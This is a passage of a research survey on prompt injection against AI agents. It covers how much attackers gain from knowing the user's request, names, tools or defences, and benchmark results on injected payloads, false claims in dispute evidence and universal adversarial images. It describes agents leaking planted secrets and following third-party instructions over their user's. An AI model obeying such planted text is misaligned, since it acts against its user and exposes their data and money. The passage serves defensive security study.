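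Knowledge still affects which labels an attacker can achieve. The attacker has to know or guess the topic to write an on-topic payload. Chang and colleagues point out that a conditional payload can remove the need to guess, because it is on-topic whenever it acts.

Official guidance doesn't separate these kinds of knowledge either. NIST's definitions cover only knowledge of the machine-learning system, so the attackers in SAVOR and *TopicAttack* both count as black-box, although one has read the user's request and the other hasn't. Hou and colleagues noticed the problem and called their setting "victim-internals-black-box and target-metadata-visible". *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a fourth category, no-box, for an attacker with no knowledge of the system and no direct access to it. That fits a stranger who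 has never used Maria's assistant, but it too leaves out what the stranger knows about Maria.

A list of what the attacker knows and can do is more informative than a label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study that attacked seven defences for image classifiers, used such a list instead of redefining the vocabulary again. The list covers what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness used at test time, and whether the attacker may send queries. The columns of the table above could serve as a similar list for agents.

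The list would also need to include what the attacker can observe while the agent is working. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines three grades of observer for agents whose tool calls a monitor approves or blocks. The weakest sees the calls that the monitor allows. The next also sees when each step happens, as someone timing the agent's replies would. The strongest also sees refused requests, for instance through an error message or a log. The paper excludes attackers who run a search engine that the agent consults, since they could read the agent's query, which may contain the user's data, before choosing a reply. Such an attacker would start out knowing as little as Maria's stranger and learn part of the context during the attack.

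### Where the stated attacker and the test disagree

A test procedure can give the attacker knowledge that the threat model rules out. *TopicAttack* assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the application. But in its tests on agents, an attack counts as successful only if the agent calls a particular tool, so the attacker's goals have to match the agent's tools. One attack asks the agent to give a friend of the attacker permanent access to a named brand of smart lock. An attacker who knew nothing about the application would have to guess that the victim owned that lock and had connected it to the agent.

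The chatbot tests also make the attacker's guess about the topic more likely to be right. They use questions from two reading-comprehension and trivia collections, and each document is there to help answer the question. A worker who asks an assistant to clear the inbox or book a room gives the attacker no such help. A smaller doubt is whether the attacker really doesn't know the defence, as *TopicAttack* states. The closing reminder is designed to overcome a common defence, in which the developer repeats the user's request after the outside text. A real attacker could make the same guess because the defence is well known, but this means the paper's attacker has a good idea of which defences are likely.

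In SAVOR, Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one observation, meaning one piece of outside content that the agent reads. But in their tests on Agent Security Bench, the attacker's payload appears in every observation except the last. They disclose this and built a second benchmark, OpenClaw-IPI, that inserts the payload only once. Against the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SAVOR succeeded in 80.3% of cases on the first benchmark and 82.5% on the second. These similar rates don't rule out that repetition helped, since the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, tools and scoring.

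Hou and colleagues motivate their work with attackers who prepare content before deployment and get a single chance at an unknown agent. SAVOR is "one-shot", the term in the paper's title, in that it gets only one run per test case, and it keeps the tools or goals used for practice separate from those used for scoring. But it writes a new payload for each case after reading the user's instruction, which Maria's stranger cannot read.

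AutoPI and the tailored attacks of Hofer and colleagues tune payloads on the same cases they later score. This is consistent with their stated threat models, which assume the attacker knows the case. It would be a serious error in a test of an attacker who isn't supposed to know the case, just as an exam mark means little if the student practised on the same paper. AutoPI's attacker also learns from the benchmark's checker whether each attempt worked, while an outside attacker has to infer this from whatever response reaches them, if any.

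To fill gaps in existing tests, Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo office cases in which GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted every attack, and had a language model rewrite them as conditional, on-topic attacks on the content of the agent's work. The new versions succeeded in 7 of the 40 cases (17.5%). Chang and colleagues gave the rewriting model the user's request and instructed it to derive the payload's condition from that request. The model could also make small changes to the request, which no outside attacker can do. They present the comparison as descriptive, and it does reveal weaknesses that the original cases missed. But the 17.5% success rate applies to an attacker who knows the full request and can also make small changes to it.

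Some papers acknowledge in advance that their tests don't fully match the attacker they assume. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the exact task, but pairs every payload with a task it fits.

### The case for a well-informed attacker

The standard argument for assuming a knowledgeable attacker comes from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They were writing about image classifiers, after a series of defences had failed soon after publication. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle and say testers should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, even if the attacker has only black-box access to the model. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show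 that some defences failed even then, and Carlini and colleagues report that the pair discourage others from citing that paper to justify assuming an unaware attacker.

One reason for the rule is that secrets leak. *Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting system prompts from leading models using only ordinary chat access, with no prior knowledge of the prompt or the defences. It counts an extraction as successful when repeated attempts and different techniques produce consistent text. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with the true prompt, since a model could produce the same wrong prompt every time. Another reason is that customers share designs, as with Codex's published instructions, so an attacker who studies one customer's assistant learns about all the others'.

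A defence that depends on obscurity can also fail suddenly. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in the original reports. Once attackers adapted to the defences, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of the twelve. A vendor relying on the original figures would have had no warning, because all attacks on a secret defence look ineffective until someone works out how it operates.

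SAVOR gives a rough idea of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. Hou and colleagues let it practise against a defence that marks off outside text with delimiters, then tested it against one that warns the model about injected instructions. On Agent Security Bench, it succeeded in 72.5% of cases, compared with 76.0% when it had practised against the defence it was tested on. On OpenClaw-IPI, the figures were 68.3% and 83.3%. The size of the second gap is uncertain because it amounts to nine cases out of 60 in a single run, but SAVOR succeeded in most cases on both benchmarks even after practising against the wrong defence.

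There is also a logical argument from Carlini and colleagues that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. The same is true of I and U, since an uninformed attacker can't do better than an informed one who rarely succeeds. In practice, this holds only if testers search well for attacks. They can't take that for granted, because Hofer and colleagues' universal payloads slightly outperformed their tailored ones on one model. *TopicAttack* broke StruQ without any stated knowledge of it, which is strong evidence against StruQ. But a defence's success against such a weak attacker is poor evidence of safety. Another defence, SecAlign, held the same attack to a 0.4% success rate on Llama3-8B, yet on another small model, Qwen2-7B, the attack succeeded against SecAlign in 92% of cases.

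### The case for realism

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They asked researchers who claim a security purpose to describe at least one plausible situation in which their attacker would exist. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the one by Carlini and colleagues, so the two positions are less opposed than they may look.

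Gilmer and colleagues objected mainly to limits on what the attacker could do. Many papers allowed only changes to an image that were too small for a person to notice. But someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. This realistic attacker has more freedom than the standard test allowed. The same can be true of attackers who target agents. A realistic stranger knows less about Maria's request than SAVOR's attacker does, but can send her ten emails or write to a thousand of her colleagues.

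Other critics think attackers can't get full knowledge of the model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks "unrealistic against most real-world systems" because companies guard their models' parameters closely. This is a good reason to doubt that gradient attacks on a hosted model are realistic. It doesn't apply to agents that run on open-weights models, and it is irrelevant to whether the attacker knows the defence or the request.

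Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made the objection about methods in the title of their 2023 paper on the gap between research and practice, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a paper on stealing models, cites it. Cui and colleagues' results suggest that attackers may lose little by using simple methods. On Llama 3, five simple ways of introducing the attacker's instruction succeeded in 39.7% of cases on average, compared with 24.6% for 16 complex ones. Most of the complex ones were elaborate role-play and similar jailbreaks, which Cui and colleagues think are more likely to trigger a model's safety training. These are averages, though, and a capable attacker would use the best wording available.

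Cheap methods are also becoming more sophisticated. Hou and colleagues report that generating a SAVOR payload costs less than a hundredth of a cent, not counting the practice beforehand. An attacker who would never have computed a gradient can now have a language model write a separate payload for every target. Testers who model low-budget attackers should therefore not assume that those attackers all use the same text.

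The most practical argument for realism is that testing against the wrong attacker can misdirect a vendor's effort. In the original example with Maria's three requests, a tailored payload succeeds with probability 0.6 when it matches the request, and the general payload succeeds with probability 0.3. Suppose one fix halves the success of matching payloads and changes nothing else. The informed attacker's success falls from 0.60 to 0.30, but the uninformed attacker still sends the general payload and still succeeds with probability 0.30. Suppose another fix instead cuts the general payload's success to 0.1. The uninformed attacker's best result falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.27, but the informed attacker is unaffected, so a test that assumes full knowledge shows no benefit. A vendor that measures only the informed attacker's success would always choose the first fix, even if all its attackers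 were uninformed.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a test's design should depend on its purpose. They expect a test of whether real adversaries can fool a particular spam filter to look very different from a test of a self-driving car's worst-case behaviour. Their argument for revealing the defence to the attacker is convincing for both purposes, because a defence stays in place while many attackers study it. Revealing Maria's request is harder to justify on the same grounds.

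### Does Kerckhoffs's principle cover a private request?

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker knows a system's design but not its key. Carlini and colleagues let a defender treat information as secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tries to meet both conditions. It transforms each image with a public algorithm and a secret key that the defender chooses, before the classifier receives the image. The paper argues that nobody can extract the key from the model or its training data, and that the defender can replace the key by retraining the model. Retraining is a slow way to change a key, but it is possible.

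A system prompt does not work as a key, because attackers can often extract it and a vendor that rewrites it after a leak will need to include much the same instructions. Testers should therefore treat it as part of the design. The random suffix that LLMail-Inject's organisers added to their mail tool's name is much closer to a key, since they could easily replace it. It would stop working as one if an attacker could get the assistant to repeat it.

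Maria's request isn't part of the design, because the vendor didn't write it and it changes every time. It also makes a poor key. If an attacker learns that she wants her invoices summarised, she can't replace the request, because she still wants them summarised. An attacker may have no way to extract the request from her private session but may be able to guess it, because office workers make a fairly small number of common requests. A good key is much harder to guess because it is one of an enormous number of equally likely values.

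The closest match in Carlini and colleagues' discussion is randomness that a defence draws afresh for each input. They allow the defender to keep the drawn value secret as long as the attacker knows its distribution. In Maria's case, the attacker would know how often she makes each kind of request, but not which one she will make today. This is the uninformed attacker whose best result is U, and it is close to Hofer and colleagues' universal setting. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports giving the attacker the system prompt, the tools, the defence and the frequencies of requests, but it doesn't require giving the attacker the request itself.

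It also doesn't let the vendor count the request's secrecy as a defence. In the earlier example, where Maria asks for a summary 80% of the time, a stranger who always sends the summary payload succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, because that payload also works one time in ten on her other requests. Knowing the day's request would raise this only to 0.60. A vendor that promises safety for every request also has to consider the attacker who guesses correctly, so it needs I or a worst-case figure as well as U.

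Attackers can sometimes influence the user's request too. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The attacker wrote a fault report that looked genuine so that the user would ask the agent to deal with it. The hidden goal was to get the agent to copy private code into a public place. The attacker didn't need to find out what the user would ask, because the report prompted the request.

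## Experiments that change what the attacker knows

Researchers can directly measure how much knowing the context helps an attacker by running an attack twice, once with a fact about the target and once without it. Few have done this, and most of those tests used small facts, such as a name. Other studies vary how well the payload fits its setting. Knowing the context would help an attacker improve that fit, but a payload can also fit better by luck or because its general wording is good.

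### Right names, wrong names and no names

AgentDojo's stock payload is written as a message from the user to the model. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues ran it against GPT-4o several times, changing only the names filled in. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, repeated the comparison on the same model with AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They paired each task with four attacker goals, each of which was to make the agent email out personal data it had seen during the task.

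| Names in the payload | Attack success, all workplaces (2024) | Attack success, banking data leaks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic ("the user", "the model") | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Correct user, generic model | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Generic user, correct model | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.79% |
| Wrong user, generic model | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Generic user, wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

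In the 2024 test, knowing both names raised the attack's success rate by 1.9 percentage points, or 12 of the 629 cases. Sampling error on each rate is about four points either way, so the true gain could be zero. A wrong name lowered the rate by about 22 points, which is far too much to be chance.

A wrong guess can hurt the attack more than a right one helps it. The generic wording is already true of every user and model, so nothing in the agent's context contradicts it, and a correct name removes little doubt. A wrong name gives the model evidence that the message is not from its user, or is not meant for it. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the figures.

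An attacker who is unsure of a name can leave it out. If Maria's stranger is 90% sure of her name, using it gives an expected success rate of 0.9 × 46.1 + 0.1 × 23.2 = 43.8%, which is below the 45.8% for the generic wording. The stranger would have to be almost 99% sure before the name was worth including. Knowing both names therefore adds about two points, while the 22-point loss comes from acting on a false belief. A tester who compared correct names only with wrong ones would fail to separate the two effects and make the knowledge look more than ten times as valuable as it was.

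The 2025 repetition by Alizadeh and colleagues neither confirms nor contradicts the penalty found in 2024. Its penalty was only 1.59 percentage points, or about one case among 64 pairs of task and goal. The attack seldom worked even with generic names, so wrong names could not reduce its successes by much. A quarter of the cases asked only for the user's password, which GPT-4o never sent in the main test even when the payload had both names right. If wrong names halved the success rate, as in 2024, Alizadeh and colleagues would still have had roughly a one in ten chance of seeing as many successes as they did.

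Both teams also found that phrasing affected the success rate. Picking the most successful of four phrasings for each task raised the rate by about 10 percentage points in the 2024 test and 2.5 in the 2025 test, though part of the increase was due to luck.

### Familiar colleagues and long conversations

Knowing whom the user works with could be more useful to an attacker than knowing the user's name. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 120 attack scenarios in simulated workplaces, mostly for the OpenClaw agent. The workspace files name the user's colleagues, and the hostile emails come from senders with matching names. In one comparison, the researchers replaced every name in the workspace with a role title, such as "the incident commander", and left the hostile content unchanged. They ran eight cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each containing five planted secrets. The agent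 leaked all 40 secrets when the workspace contained names and 19 when it contained role titles.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent trusts senders it can match to a known colleague. This is plausible, and it would make a staff list useful to an attacker. But the comparison changes the workspace, not the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who didn't know any colleague's name would have to invent one, which the agent could check against the real names. Neither version of the test covers this situation. Secrets within a case also tend to leak together, so the effective sample is smaller than it looks.

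The same researchers varied the length of the conversation in eight finance cases. Sonnet 4.6's attack success rate rose from 50% with 10 turns to 77.5% with 64, and GPT-5.1's rose from 75% to 95%. Eight cases can't produce a rate of 77.5%, so the researchers probably counted individual secrets here too. Most of the increase came within the first 40 turns. The researchers attribute the rise to the agent learning the team's habits and becoming more willing to follow instructions from sources it trusts. A simpler explanation could also be that longer conversations give the agent more chances to leak secrets. In the full 64-turn version, the user spends the last 16 turns asking for documents in which the secrets could appear, and a 10-turn conversation has no room for 16 such requests.

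Whichever explanation is right, the stranger can't see how long Maria has been talking to her assistant. If conversation length changes the success rate this much, it belongs among the contexts that a tester averages over. AgentDojo's cases all start with no earlier conversation, so they cover only one end of the range.

### Text suited to the setting

By September 2026, AgentDojo's stock payload had stopped working on some newer models. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) used ten AgentDojo tasks in which the agent reads a record that someone else wrote. Lia and Dipta put one of three texts in that record and ran each task four times per model. The table gives the number of runs, out of 40, in which the agent followed the instructions in the text.

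| Model | AgentDojo's stock attack | Extra action, worded to suit the record | Change to the user's task, requested by another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 0 | 7 | 24 |

In one task, the user wants to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner, and the attacker plants text in the subject line of the friend's payment. The stock attack replaces the subject line with a message, supposedly from the user, that asks for a small payment to an outside account. The second text keeps the friend's original subject line and presents the same payment as a condition for releasing the money. The third is written as if by the friend and asks the agent to send any refund to the friend's sister.

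The first two texts in this example have the same goal, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of suitable wording. That wording made no difference on two of the models and produced seven successes on the third model. Most of the increase comes with the third text, which changes both the speaker and the goal. It redirects a payment the agent was already going to make, so the agent never has to start an unrelated action.

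It is also a request that a real friend might make and a human assistant might well grant, so the 34 successes are not comparable to 34 thefts. Lia and Dipta count compliance as a failure because only the user may change the task. Their system prompt told the agent never to ask anyone for confirmation, which ruled out the most sensible response. For a vendor, the result is evidence that agents let third parties revise a user's instructions, but it does not show that a stranger with the right wording can steal money 85% of the time.

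The stock attack never worked in 120 runs, even with both names correct, so researchers can no longer use it on these tasks and models to measure how much a wrong name lowers the success rate. To repeat the 2024 comparison, they will need a payload that sometimes succeeds.

Lia and Dipta's main experiment covers 16 models and a different set of tasks. In runs with several hazards, agents that received the text followed another person's change to the task 46.2% of the time and a planted request for an unrelated action 19.5% of the time. Who sent the change made little difference. In tests with no other hazard, agents acted on 40.3% of requests from family members, 47.8% from friends and 43.5% from coworkers or managers. Wei and colleagues had suggested that the sender's role matters because, in one case, an email from a company's treasurer succeeded and one from its chief financial officer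 failed. The larger experiment gives little support to a general effect of the sender's role, but it didn't test the effect of matching a request to the sender's job.

The channel did appear to matter. Planted requests for unrelated actions made the agents fail 3.6% of the tasks they could otherwise complete when the request was in an email, and 24.3% when it was in a text message. Each task had its planted request in only one place, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the tasks in the two groups.

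Two earlier studies also link an attack's success to how well it fits the user's task. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) tested a web agent whose stored plan the attacker could alter. Injections unrelated to the user's task never succeeded on privacy goals, while injections that led from the user's task towards the attacker's goal succeeded in 53.3% of cases. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a test of attacks displayed on screen, changed the user's request instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task more often when the user had asked it to reply to emails than when the user had asked for a summary. Changing the request while keeping the attack fixed can show how S(d,c) varies with the context, but not how much an attacker would gain by learning the request and rewriting the payload. Hou and colleagues also caution that their matched examples do not prove that fitting the task is enough for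 success.

### How far wording alone shifts results

When a better-informed attacker writes a different payload and does better, the cause may be the new wording rather than the information. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) measured how large such wording effects can be. They changed tool names in three benchmarks while keeping the task, the harmful action and the scoring the same, and collected 28,904 runs.

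In Agent Security Bench, the attacker supplies a tool, often with an alarming name such as "DNSPoisoning". Replacing the alarming names with neutral ones such as "DNSConfiguration" raised the success rate from 36.7% to 48.3% on GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures count only runs in which the agent called the tool and never refused. In MCPTox, the hostile instruction is in a tool's description and the name is usually harmless. Giving those tools alarming names lowered the success rate from 32.0% to 21.0% on GPT-5-mini and from 9.0% to 4.9% on Haiku 4.5.

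A further test on MCPTox casts doubt on the explanation that alarming words put the model on guard. The researchers gave the tools harmless names that matched the alarming ones in length, capitalisation and number of tokens. These names lowered the success rate on GPT-5-mini by 8.5 points, most of the 11-point drop, but had almost no effect on Haiku 4.5. On AgentDojo, where the attacker misuses ordinary tools, adding alarming words to the name and description of a tool that the attack needed changed the success rate on GPT-4o-mini by only half a point.

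An attacker who supplies a tool can choose its name, so even an attacker who knows nothing about the victim can get the gain of 12 to 13 points on Agent Security Bench. Karamchandani and colleagues point out that the benchmark's original names therefore understate what its attacker can achieve. The neutral names may also have changed what some tools appeared to do. When the team tried to build a stricter set of replacement names, only 10 of 30 passed a blind check that the name still described the same function.

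Other studies report wording effects that are at least as large:

- *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) offered agents an unfamiliar tool without any hostile description. They never used it when it had a bland generic name, but used it in 39% of cases on average when it had a plausible business name.
- *AgentCanary* (2026) replaced one stock template with another that stressed importance, which raised one of its failure rates for Qwen 3.5-397B from 0.6% to 24.9%.

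Choosing a plausible business name takes some general knowledge of office software, and choosing a template takes none of the victim's context.

A fair test of knowledge therefore needs a control payload of the same length and style that contains no real information about the target. The experiments on names and fit lack one. A fair test also needs enough runs to rule out ordinary variation. Karamchandani and colleagues ran identical MCPTox inputs as two separate conditions, and the results differed by about two points, which is as much as AgentDojo's attacker gained from knowing both names.

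### False claims about a task in progress

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' task-tampering benchmark of November 2026 has limited but realistic knowledge. They are a legitimate participant in the user's affairs, such as a vendor, a contributor to a software project or a buyer in a dispute. They know the public structure of the environment and can foresee which decisions will use the material that people in their role supply. They cannot see the exact request, the internal records or other people's private data.

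The attacker tries to influence a decision within the agent's existing task rather than give it a new one. In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item a buyer received. The user specifies that the platform's order record determines the refund, and the record authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a false statement meant to raise the refund to $1,074.99. Zhang and colleagues define an attack as text planted to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine.

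The benchmark has 90 such cases, 28 in an office, 31 in software maintenance and 31 in an online marketplace. For each case, the researchers kept the request, the attacker's role, the location of the text and the harmful outcome fixed, and varied which of the agent's beliefs the text was meant to change. They wrote up to three versions of each kind of claim, 1,343 in all, plus one combined attack per case. The table shows average success rates across five models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). It compares results with no defence to results with the component of the DRIFT defence that removes suspected injections.

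| What the text misleads the agent about | Example from the refund case | No defence | Suspected injections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Asks for the higher refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds a repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system can't process a smaller amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
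| The meaning of a value | The displayed amount excludes a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state | The authorised total is the higher amount | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Several of these at once | | 21.8% | 14.0% |

Asking openly for the wrong outcome was less successful than lying about the rule, the available actions or the current state, and it was the easiest attack to filter out. In the runs examined in detail, on GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the filter completely removed 78% to 85% of the texts about the goal, but only 26% to 34% of those about the current state or the meaning of a value. A false statement about an order looks much like any other statement about an order. The pattern broadly held on both models when the texts were rewritten to evade a separate detector. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar with three web pages shown to Sonnet 4.6. The agent refused two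 that told it to update a record, but it reported a false discrepancy from the third as fact.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences in total. (ARGUS in this table is a 2026 defence, not the study of images and audio with the same name.)

| Defence | Method | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
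| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, filter only | Removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks tool calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Requires evidence for each call that changes something | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Accepts key values only from trusted fields | 1.3% | 13.3% |

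Progent barely helped because the attack uses a tool that the task needs and changes only a value, such as the amount. In the same detailed runs, Progent and the full version of DRIFT blocked fewer than one in ten of the harmful calls the agent tried to make. CaMeL's attack rate, like Command R+'s on AgentDojo, may be low partly because the agent can finish so few tasks.

The attacker can't know that the user's task will reach the targeted decision, but every test case guarantees that it does. The 17.0% is therefore the success rate for requests that reach that decision. If the agent set a refund amount in only half of the sessions in which it read the buyer's evidence, and the attack failed in the rest, the overall rate would be 8.5%. A buyer would probably do better than that, because people mostly open dispute evidence to settle disputes, but a vendor whose shared document serves many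 purposes might not.

Every request in the benchmark also states which source should settle the matter, which probably lowers the measured risk by giving the agent a clear reason to reject the false claim. Maria would seldom write such a careful request. The benchmark doesn't measure how often requests reach the decision or how much vaguer requests would help the attacker, so the 17.0% could be too high or too low for a real marketplace.

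The benchmark isolates the kind of false claim well, but it doesn't vary the attacker's knowledge. Two reviewers checked that each attack used only invented claims or information available to the attacker's role, and they agreed on 92.8% of the designed cases. This check limits how much of the designers' own knowledge got into the payloads. Adding an attacker who has read the exact request, with the same cases and goals, would directly test how much knowing the request helps.

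### Tools, system prompts and requests

Researchers have the components to test how knowing the target's tools affects planted payloads, but have not yet combined them. AgentDojo offers a variant of its attack that discloses the available tools, which *AttriGuard* (2026) uses as one of four fixed attacks. The templates also differ in other wording, so comparing their success rates wouldn't isolate the effect of disclosing the tools. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) controls the wording better by keeping the same tool and recipient across four styles of payload, but its attacker always knows which tool to use. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to a clean test. It gives the attacker inaccurate tool descriptions and varies how many stand-in tools the attacker builds for practice. More stand-ins helped, up to about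 five. However, that attacker is trying to extract the information behind a tool, so the result may not hold for one who plants text and waits for an agent to read it.

None of these experiments compares an attacker who has read the system prompt with one who hasn't. The nearest substitute is SAVOR's practice against the wrong defence, which lowered its score by 4 to 15 points. That experiment covers only the defensive instructions, not the other things a system prompt may contain, such as the names of tools or the conditions for using them.

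More studies have examined knowledge of the user's request, but usually together with other information. Hofer and colleagues' tailored attacker learns the request along with file names and recipients. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), the model that writes the payloads receives the request, the tool descriptions and an accepted solution to the task, so the results don't show which of them helped. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that its attacker must predict what the user will ask, but its test of single injections pairs each hostile page with the expected request and so doesn't measure the effect of wrong predictions.

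A controlled test would have one model write payloads for the same goal, at the same length and with the same number of attempts, under four conditions. The model would see the exact request, only the type of request, no request, or a wrong request presented as the real one. The testers would then score every payload on the same set of contexts. The wrong-request condition matters because wrong names in AgentDojo lowered the attacker's success by over ten times as much as the right names raised it.

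## Images built to work on unseen prompts and screens

An attacker who can't find out the user's request can try to build a payload that works for any request. Researchers who attack image classifiers had already solved a similar problem, in which the attacker doesn't know which photograph the classifier will receive. They used optimisation to find a single change that works on as many likely photographs as possible. By 2025, the same approach could produce an image that hijacked a computer-controlling agent on requests and screens the attacker hadn't used to build it, but only if the attacker had built the image using the agent's own model.

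### One change for every photograph

An image classifier gives each picture a label, such as "turtle". An attacker can often change the label by adding a perturbation, a small adjustment to the pixel values. Earlier attacks computed a new perturbation for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single one that would work on most photographs. If x is a random photograph, k(x) its label and v the perturbation, they required

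P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.

Here δ is the largest share of photographs on which the attack is allowed to fail, and ξ limits the size of v so that people will hardly notice it. This is the uninformed attacker's problem, with v as the payload and the photograph as the context, except that the attacker accepts any v that reaches the required success rate.

The algorithm works through a set of sample photographs. Whenever the perturbation v fails to change a photograph's label, it finds the smallest extra change that would push that photograph across the classifier's decision boundary, the surface that separates one label from another. It adds this change to v, trims v back to the size limit and moves on. With 10,000 sample photographs and a limit of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network.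 On networks other than the one used to build them, they changed the labels of 39% to 74%.

One perturbation can work on many photographs because the directions in which a small change alters the classifier's label are similar from one photograph to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many photographs and found that most of these perturbations lay close to a small set of shared directions. On one network, a random perturbation changed the labels of 10% of photographs. A random mixture of the 100 main shared directions, with the same overall size, changed 38%, and the optimised perturbation changed 85%.

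Any wrong label counted as a success in these tests. The perturbations mostly pushed photographs towards a few "dominant" labels that the attacker did not choose. An attacker who wants an agent to forward a particular file needs much more control over the model's output.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave the attacker that control but changed what was unknown. Their attacker knows the object and picks the wrong label, but can't control the angle, distance or lighting from which a camera will see the object. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered version x′ of the original x that maximises

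E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[distance between t(x′) and t(x)].

Here, y is the label the attacker wants, and t is a random change in viewing conditions, drawn from a distribution the attacker chooses. The weight λ controls how closely x′ must resemble the original. At each step, the method samples viewing conditions, computes how each pixel affects the average score, and adjusts the pixels accordingly.

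Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images to make a classifier give each one a label they had chosen, then tested each image under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time, and 83.4% of the time for simulated three-dimensional objects. They also printed a plastic turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball that it labelled an espresso in 59 of 100.

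The method is not guaranteed to work in conditions outside the chosen distribution. Covering a wider range of conditions generally takes a more visible change, and some ranges are too wide for any change to work. Robustness to one unknown also doesn't ensure robustness to another. In preliminary tests, Athalye and colleagues found that perturbations built to work on any photograph did not automatically survive transformations such as rotation. An attacker therefore has to include every important unknown in the average.

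### Unknown prompts, tasks and models

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text. Typically, a vision encoder converts the picture into numbers, which a language model processes together with the user's prompt. An attacker who plants a picture may not know the prompt, the task, the other pictures in view or the model. *GhostPrompt* (2026) distinguishes attacks that transfer between models from those that transfer between inputs. It names two methods, CroPA and CIA, that optimise one image over many prompts.

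In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024) assumed that the attacker doesn't know the target's model, data or task. They built a perturbation that stopped a stand-in model from matching a picture with its caption. A perturbation optimised for many steps on one model tends to rely on that model's peculiarities, so they trained on varied mixtures of pictures to reduce this. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) made the same assumptions but also replaced one word of the accompanying text. An attacker could do that in captions they write themselves, but not in another user's request.

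An attacker who doesn't know the prompt can also optimise the image without using any text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, attacked only the vision encoder, using 200,000 images and no prompts. They found its middle layers most vulnerable, particularly the "value vectors", which carry the content that one part of the picture passes to another. Corrupting these affects whatever the language model does next. On a standard test of questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 80.0 to 0.3 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 78.8 to 42.8.

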